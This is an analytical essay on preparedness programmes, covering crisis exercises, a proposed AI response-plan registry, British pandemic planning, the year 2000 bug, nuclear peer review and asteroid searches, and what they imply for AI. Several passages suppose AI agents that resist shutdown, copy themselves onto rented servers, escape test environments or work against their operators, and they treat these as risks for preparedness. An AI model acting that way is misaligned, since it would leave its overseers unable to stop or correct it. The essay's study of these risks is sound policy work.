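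*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concluded that there is too little research to know whether the techniques for assessing exercises are effective. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, recommends choosing scenarios and participants carefully, training the people who run the exercise, and planning how to turn its lessons into improvements. This advice is sensible, but it comes mostly from experience rather than from comparisons between organizations.

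In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information. Researchers have also run exercises on imagined AI emergencies. These exercises have produced the playbook and some informed opinions, but it is still unknown whether they would help anyone respond faster.

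An exercise could produce stronger evidence if its organizers timed a specific task. Suppose staff at a company take 50 minutes to shut down a misbehaving AI agent in their first drill, because two people each think the other has the password. If they take eight minutes in an unannounced drill six months later, they have become better prepared for that task, though not necessarily for an agent that resists being shut down.

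### A registry of response plans

All these interventions mostly help one organization at a time. In an AI emergency, developers, cloud companies and governments would have to act together. The public registry that Mengesha proposes, called the Scenario Response Registry, is meant to help them do so. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, each with a specified harm.
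2. Every organization that would have to respond files an if-then plan, which states what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

Suppose the scenario is a model that has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to alert the cloud company within an hour, the cloud company plans to shut the servers down as soon as it receives a legal order, and the government plans to issue an order within two days. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they could leave the model running for two days. The authority could notice this in advance and ask the government to prepare a faster order, or ask the cloud company to write a contract that lets it act without one.

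Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public computing or government contracts, and inspecting companies with poor plans more often. Some filings would have to stay confidential, since a detailed plan could help an attacker or reveal a company's abilities to its rivals.

The proposal borrows from existing systems. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing incidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. But these systems took decades to develop, and countries have often been slow to build the capacity the health rules require.

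Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or the companies it is supposed to challenge might influence its choices. Organizations might also file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, making everyone feel safer than they should. This last problem is the most serious because a registry collects written plans. Regular drills would reveal some of the plans that wouldn't work.

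Another objection is that a registry without enforcement cannot make anyone keep a promise. Mengesha replies that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. This argument is reasonable for coordination problems, such as the two-day delay in the example, which all three organizations would presumably want to fix. It is less convincing when a company would lose money by acting. Nobody has tried the registry yet, though a small version would need only some scenarios, a few willing organizations, a reviewer and regular exercises.

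### What the successful programmes had and AI lacks

The interventions with the best evidence dealt with frequent events that people could learn from, used a fix they already knew how to apply, and had someone who could insist on it. The table compares them with their AI counterparts.

| Intervention | Frequent events | Known fix | Enforcer | AI counterpart in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's building code | 18 tropical storms in ten years | Stronger construction | Local inspectors | Laws requiring published safety frameworks; effect not evaluated |
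| Aviation reporting and safety team | Many small errors among millions of flights | Often, such as ground-warning devices | The FAA | Incident-reporting duties; too recent to evaluate |
| Bank stress tests | Regular loan losses, though few crises | More capital | The Federal Reserve | Outside audits; not yet evaluated |
| Fix-it workshops | Frequent fires, rare large earthquakes | Securing objects and similar steps | None | No established counterpart |
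| Crisis exercises | Few large emergencies | Depends on the gap found | Usually none | A few exercises; participants' opinions only |

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of having an enforcer, since the European Commission can now fine developers and restrict their models. But the Commission still needs specific requirements to enforce. A building inspector can check whether a roof is properly fastened, but an official cannot tell from a developer's safety framework whether the company could regain control of an escaped model.

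Only some AI risks have known fixes. Companies know how to limit an agent's access to the internet, require a person to approve payments, and keep a way to work without AI. Regulators could require measures like these and evaluate them much as Simmons and colleagues evaluated the building code, by comparing losses at organizations that had to adopt them with losses elsewhere. No equivalent measure exists for a highly capable system that is working against its operators.

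AI has no record of catastrophes to learn from, but it does produce many small failures, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Aviation's experience suggests that organizations can learn from such failures if staff report them without fear and somebody has the authority to act on the reports. Mengesha argues that this is harder with AI because its harms do not fall into clear categories and may leave less time to respond.

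The speed of change in AI also makes effects hard to measure. The Florida study needed ten years of loss data, but hurricanes changed little in that time. A ten-year evaluation of an AI safeguard would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Researchers may learn more from measures that stay relevant from one model to the next, such as how quickly staff notice that an agent has left its test environment and how long they take to stop it.

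## National programmes compared: pandemics, the year 2000 bug, nuclear power and asteroids

Governments and industries usually combine inspections, drills and reporting rules in programmes that run for years. Only some of these programmes achieve their goals. Britain planned for a pandemic for more than a decade and was not ready for Covid-19. American organizations repaired most of their important computer systems before the year 2000, and nuclear operators began inspecting one another after an accident in 1979. NASA found nearly all the largest near-Earth asteroids, but fewer than half of the medium-sized ones it was supposed to find by 2020.

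### Britain's pandemic plans

Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2019 many people thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

The government had tested its plans in October 2016. Exercise Cygnus lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved nations, local emergency groups and six prisons. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organizers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

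The table shows what happened next, according to Hallett.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee chaired by the prime minister calls for more work on pandemics but does not discuss the exercise's main conclusion. It never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| August 2017 | The head of civil emergency planning warns that the health department has not committed enough resources |
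| April 2018 | Two ministers report progress and plan another year of work, although the original deadline was early 2018 |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, with Covid-19 already spreading in China |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

Officials had implemented eight of the lessons, or 36%, in more than three and a half years. They had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but they had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would cope with a surge of patients.

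Several witnesses blamed the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took many of the same staff. But the work was already late, and Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Officials were also used to dropping work on one emergency to deal with another. The Cabinet Office had moved people and money between competing demands for at least 32 civil emergencies since 2009.

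The board may even have made ministers less worried. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had "been reassured that essentially everything was in hand" because there was a structure with resources to do the work. A minister who had asked how many of the 22 lessons were complete would have been harder to reassure. Hallett found that the government tended to create processes for solving problems instead of solving them.

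It is less clear how much the missing work would have helped. Extra social care capacity helps in any pandemic, and Hallett thinks Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. But Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, so nobody practised stopping an outbreak early, and no British exercise tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Planners had prepared for a different disease, though they had roughly the right scale in mind, since deaths involving Covid-19 in the UK passed 225,000 by June 2023.

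Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice either problem. Only 8 of 42 local emergency forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report only after another organization went to court in 2020. It did not learn about Exercise Alice, a 2016 coronavirus exercise, until 2022. The association's chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

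However, Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and had larger stockpiles of critical medicines. This is some evidence for the value of general capabilities, but the government gained them by accident while neglecting the plan it had promised to finish.

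Hallett recommended that governments hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and that after any emergency exercise they publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. The UK government published progress updates on the inquiry's recommendations in June 2025. Outsiders can now check whether the lessons of its recent national pandemic exercise go unimplemented, as many of those from Cygnus did.

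### Crimson Contagion and the money after Covid

The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, shortly before Covid-19. A City of Chicago presentation (2019) lists its four stages, from a discussion among health department staff in January 2019 to a full exercise with states, companies and federal agencies in August. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu from China around the world, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

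A draft assessment of the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise found the United States unprepared for a pandemic, and the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to New York Times reporting summarized by HuffPost. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, dates the draft to October 2019 and says its findings included too little federal funding and confusion about which agency did what. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released the official version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

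This exercise is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus because the draft came out only about two months before the first known Covid-19 cases, and no government could have fixed its funding and chain of command in that time. But officials and experts had warned about planning deficiencies for decades, according to a report by the majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

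In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a pandemic preparedness plan costing about $65 billion, and in March 2022 it asked Congress for $88 billion over five years. Congress passed neither, even during the pandemic. In March 2025 the Trump administration's health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health agencies, arguing that the pandemic was over. Many states sued to keep the money.

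Americans had just lived through a pandemic that killed more than a million of them, so lack of awareness can hardly explain this. It may have been right to end some of the spending, since agencies no longer needed to test millions of people for Covid-19. But the grants also paid for laboratories and disease tracking, which health departments would need again in the next pandemic.

### How organizations repaired the year 2000 bug

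Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1999 became 99. By the 1990s many people feared that computers would read 00 as 1900 and fail. Power stations, banks and air traffic control seemed at risk.

The American government started slowly on the year 2000 bug. In May 1997 its 24 main departments and agencies reported that 21% of their most important systems were ready. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) puts the figure at 99.9% by December 1999. The aviation regulator was badly behind in January 1998, with no central management, no overall strategy and no complete list of its important systems. By September 1999 GAO's auditors judged its progress excellent.

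A deadline that nobody could postpone helped the year 2000 effort. John Koskinen, who led the federal work, called it an "immutable deadline" in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). But the deadline was not enough by itself. In February 1999, with ten months left, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that company boards regarded the bug as a technical matter that did not need their attention.

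Several other measures kept up the pressure:

- From May 1997, agencies had to report their progress to the White House budget office every quarter.
- A House subcommittee published report cards that graded each agency. The Department of Energy said the grades got senior managers' attention.
- Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, partly for problems that agencies discovered late.
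- Auditors and outside contractors checked the work. The Defense Department's auditors alone wrote more than 200 reports.

Companies were at first afraid to tell one another what they had found about the year 2000 bug, because a customer might sue over a mistaken statement or a regulator might suspect collusion. A law passed in October 1998 gave them limited protection if they shared information in good faith. The financial markets regulator added to the pressure to disclose by reminding companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about the bug, and by taking action against brokers that failed to report.

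The United States spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, or about $350 per American. The federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion of that. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from about $300 billion to $500 billion.

### Whether the repairs were necessary

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American spy satellite system could no longer process its data and did not fully recover until 3 January. A system that warns pilots of dangerous winds failed for about two hours at eight sites, which could have mattered in bad weather. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

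The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on the year 2000 bug was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. He argues that organizations should have protected their critical systems and repaired the rest only if they broke, a policy called "fix on failure".

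Defenders of the spending give several reasons why the countries that did little were unharmed. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) suggests that they:

- depended less on computers;
- made more repairs in the last two months than anyone had noticed;
- used tools and advice from countries that had started earlier;
- set clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

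Multinational companies had also repaired their own systems abroad. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the related argument that other people's fixes protected those who did not prepare. The committee's chairman said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that some failures abroad never reached the press because people were embarrassed about them.

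These explanations are reasonable, but several also support Quiggin's case. If a country could catch up in two months with borrowed tools, some of the others had probably started too early or checked too much. The committee also found that experts had badly overestimated how many of the chips built into machinery would fail. In late 1998 they expected 2 to 3% to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests indicated a rate of about 0.001%.

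Quiggin's argument from early failures is weaker. A consultancy had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as companies began working with dates in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without more repairs. But if the true average were three critical failures a year, about 5% of years would still have none (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). Many of the systems that came through 1999 safely had also already been repaired.

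There is better evidence that the bug was real. In surveys, more than 70% of companies had already experienced date-related problems before the new year, mostly without the public noticing. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a forum post about the computer scientist Martyn Thomas's lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), reports that workers found and corrected many thousands of date errors in commercial systems. It is unclear how many of those errors would have done serious harm, and how many a technician could have fixed quickly after the new year.

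Nobody seems to have worked out whether the money spent on Y2K was well spent. Quiggin found no official comparison of costs and benefits in Australia or the United States, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* criticises the Senate committee for not examining the question closely. On the evidence available in 1998, it made sense to repair air traffic control and bank records, but probably not to check every minor office system, especially once the results of tests on chips were in.

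### The preparedness paradox

The year 2000 bug is a standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation prevents a disaster and so makes the danger look exaggerated. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers, 63% of whom thought the bug had been mostly hype.

A quiet January 2000 in a country that had repaired its computers is weak evidence about the year 2000 bug, because January would have been quiet whether or not the bug was dangerous. It is more informative if a country did nothing and was still unharmed. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that the bug was dangerous should lower that estimate to 23% after seeing this, if a dangerous bug would have spared an unprepared country only 30% of the time. If late repairs and borrowed fixes would have saved the country 70% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

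The paradox is also a convenient excuse, because it lets officials claim credit whenever nothing happens. Quiggin writes that sceptics had predicted officials would do this. To show that preparation mattered, officials need evidence from before the event, such as a list of the faults they found and a test of what each would have done if left unfixed.

AI developers may soon need such a list. If agents stop escaping from test environments in 2027, a finance director could conclude that the monitoring is unnecessary. The company could better defend the monitoring if it had listed the escape attempts its monitors stopped and worked out how far each agent could have got.

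"Fix on failure" is also a sensible policy for many AI risks. For example, a company can correct a chatbot's wrong answer after a customer complains. The policy does not work when people cannot undo the damage, or when the failure leaves them unable to make repairs, as a permanent loss of control would.

### Peer review in American nuclear power

The nuclear industry's programme began with a warning that was not passed on. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was undamaged because it was running at only 9% of full power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor asked for clearer instructions for operators at other plants, but these were not sent in time.

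On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. The operators again cut back the cooling water, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. The plant released little radiation, but the accident frightened people across the country. The regulator ordered expensive changes at plants whose operators had done nothing wrong.

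Utility executives concluded that another accident anywhere might end the whole industry. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after the executives' belief.

INPO's inspectors include experienced staff from other companies' plants. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with the industry's best practice. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives its findings to the company's chief executive. The ratings are confidential, but the institute has discussed them at an annual meeting of chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the other executives whose businesses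 it endangers.

Insurance gives operators a financial reason to improve. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a very large accident. If the damage exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator in the country can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

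Companies that share the cost of accidents have a reason to inspect each other. As a simplified example, suppose 50 companies would split the £5 billion cost of any accident equally, at £100 million each. If one becomes careless and its yearly chance of an accident rises by one percentage point, each of the other 49 loses an average of £1 million a year. Together they lose £49 million a year, so it would be worth paying £2 million to inspect the careless company. If each company paid only for its own accidents, the others would have much less reason to inspect it.

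Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve its management, but little changed until 1987, when the government regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant. Early the next year, INPO's president wrote to the company's board, severely criticising its executives, and the top two soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to close plants.

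Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990, and American plants have not had another meltdown. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its own rules in the same years, and companies had their own reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

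The reviewers could also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO's reviewers and the regulator's inspectors had visited the plant.

### Two asteroid targets

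NASA has had separate targets for finding large and medium-sized asteroids, which allows an unusually close comparison. In 1998, four years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, it agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth objects more than one kilometre wide within ten years. An object that size could damage the climate and harvests worldwide. In 2011, about three years after the deadline, NASA announced it had met the target, having found 911 of an estimated 981.

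In 2005 Congress set a second target, to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. One of these could destroy a city or devastate a region. By the deadline, astronomers had found about 40%.

The second search was much harder. A 140-metre asteroid reflects about 1/51 as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid of the same material at the same distance, because reflected light is proportional to the square of the width ((1,000/140)² ≈ 51). There are also about 25 times as many 140-metre asteroids.

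| | Over 1 km | Over 140 m |
|---|---|---|
| Year the target was set | 1998 | 2005 |
| Deadline | 2008 | 2020 |
| Estimated number | About 1,000 | About 25,000 |
| Share found | 93% by 2011 | About 40% by the end of 2020 |
| Equipment | Mostly existing telescopes | Needed a new space telescope or large new ground telescopes |
| Money | A few million dollars a year was nearly enough | Far below what the search needed for most of the period |

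NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme to meet the second target. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that the White House had not asked for the necessary money and Congress had not provided it. The budget for finding and studying near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million by 2014. That year, NASA's inspector general reported that astronomers had found about 10% of the 140-metre objects and that a single official ran the programme.

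NASA eventually approved a space telescope to search for dangerous asteroids, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, and committed to launching it by June 2028. It also tested a defence in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid, which shortened that asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Congress knew about the danger, wrote a precise target into law and gave the job to an agency that had nearly finished a similar one, but none of this secured funding for a telescope. The first search covered the largest asteroids, which posed most of the danger to civilization, so it removed more risk for much less money. Congress may therefore have been right to fund other things instead of the second target, but it could then have changed the deadline rather than leave NASA with one it could not meet.

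### Six conditions

The next table compares the programmes on six conditions that might explain their results. "Shared consequences" means that the people who had to prepare would suffer if others did not prepare.

| Condition | UK pandemic planning | US year 2000 repairs | US nuclear peer review | Asteroids over 1 km | Asteroids over 140 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Weak; officials let it slip | Yes | Regular reviews, no end date | Yes | Yes |
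| Measurable target | Partly, 22 lessons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Divided between two departments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected money | No | Yes | Yes, from members | Small but nearly enough | No, for most of the period |
| Outside verifier | No | Yes | Yes, but in private | Yes | Yes |
| Shared consequences | Weak | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| Result | Not ready | Ready on time | Large improvement | Met about three years late | Missed |

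The three successful programmes all had a measurable target, a clear owner, enough money and someone outside who could check the work. The search for smaller asteroids had all of these except enough money. A deadline did not guarantee success, since NASA missed one, and the nuclear programme succeeded without a final date. Shared consequences mattered greatly in nuclear power but cannot explain the success of the first asteroid search, because an impact would have hurt NASA no more than anyone else.

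These four cases suggest causes but do not prove them. They are well known because of how they ended, and there may be dozens of forgotten programmes that had an owner, a target and a budget and still failed. Anyone filling in the table already knows the results, which makes it tempting to see a clear owner behind every success and divided ownership behind every failure. With so few programmes and six conditions, many other explanations would fit equally well. One is that the three successes all dealt with problems that engineers already understood.

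A fairer test would start with every preparedness target that a government set in, say, 2010. One group of researchers would use documents from that year to rate the six conditions for each target, without knowing the results. Another group would find out which targets the government met.

### AI and the six conditions

AI preparedness has improved in 2026, but if the six conditions matter, it is still closer to British pandemic planning than to the other programmes.

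| Condition | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deadline | A few, such as 31 December for six American companies to hire outside auditors |
| Measurable target | For administrative steps, but not for the ability to contain a runaway system |
| Owner | Some companies name one; Britain has not publicly named a lead institution for each type of AI crisis |
| Protected money | Some research funds; companies' safety budgets are mostly unknown |
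| Outside verifier | Starting, through the European Commission and the new auditors |
| Shared consequences | Partly, since one accident could bring restrictions on every developer |

Governments could copy the year 2000 programme most easily for services that use AI. A health ministry could list the hospital departments that depend on AI and publish every quarter the share that had worked for a day without it. If the first figure were 21%, ministers would be embarrassed, as American agencies were by their report cards, and could then try to raise it. A law modelled on the 1998 one could also protect developers that tell one another in good faith about failed safeguards. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a company could not escape responsibility for an accident by describing it to its competitors.

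Loss of control is harder to treat this way, because nobody has a complete list of faults to repair. A commenter on *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* points out that the year 2000 bug and the damage to the ozone layer each needed something like a one-time investment within a few years, while greenhouse gases also need effort that continues indefinitely. AI is mostly like greenhouse gases in this respect, since every new model can bring new faults. It therefore needs something closer to nuclear inspections, which have no end date.

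Competition would make peer review harder for AI developers than it was for the nuclear industry. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without threatening its business. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Inspectors from a rival could learn how an unreleased model works, and a developer might welcome a competitor's accident if it won customers from it.

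Independent inspectors could protect those secrets, but someone would still have to make sure they were strict. Under the White House accord, the six companies choose and pay their own auditors, and each could be content with a lenient one. If the companies also had to share the cost of any serious accident, as nuclear operators do, each would have a reason to check how strict the others' auditors were.
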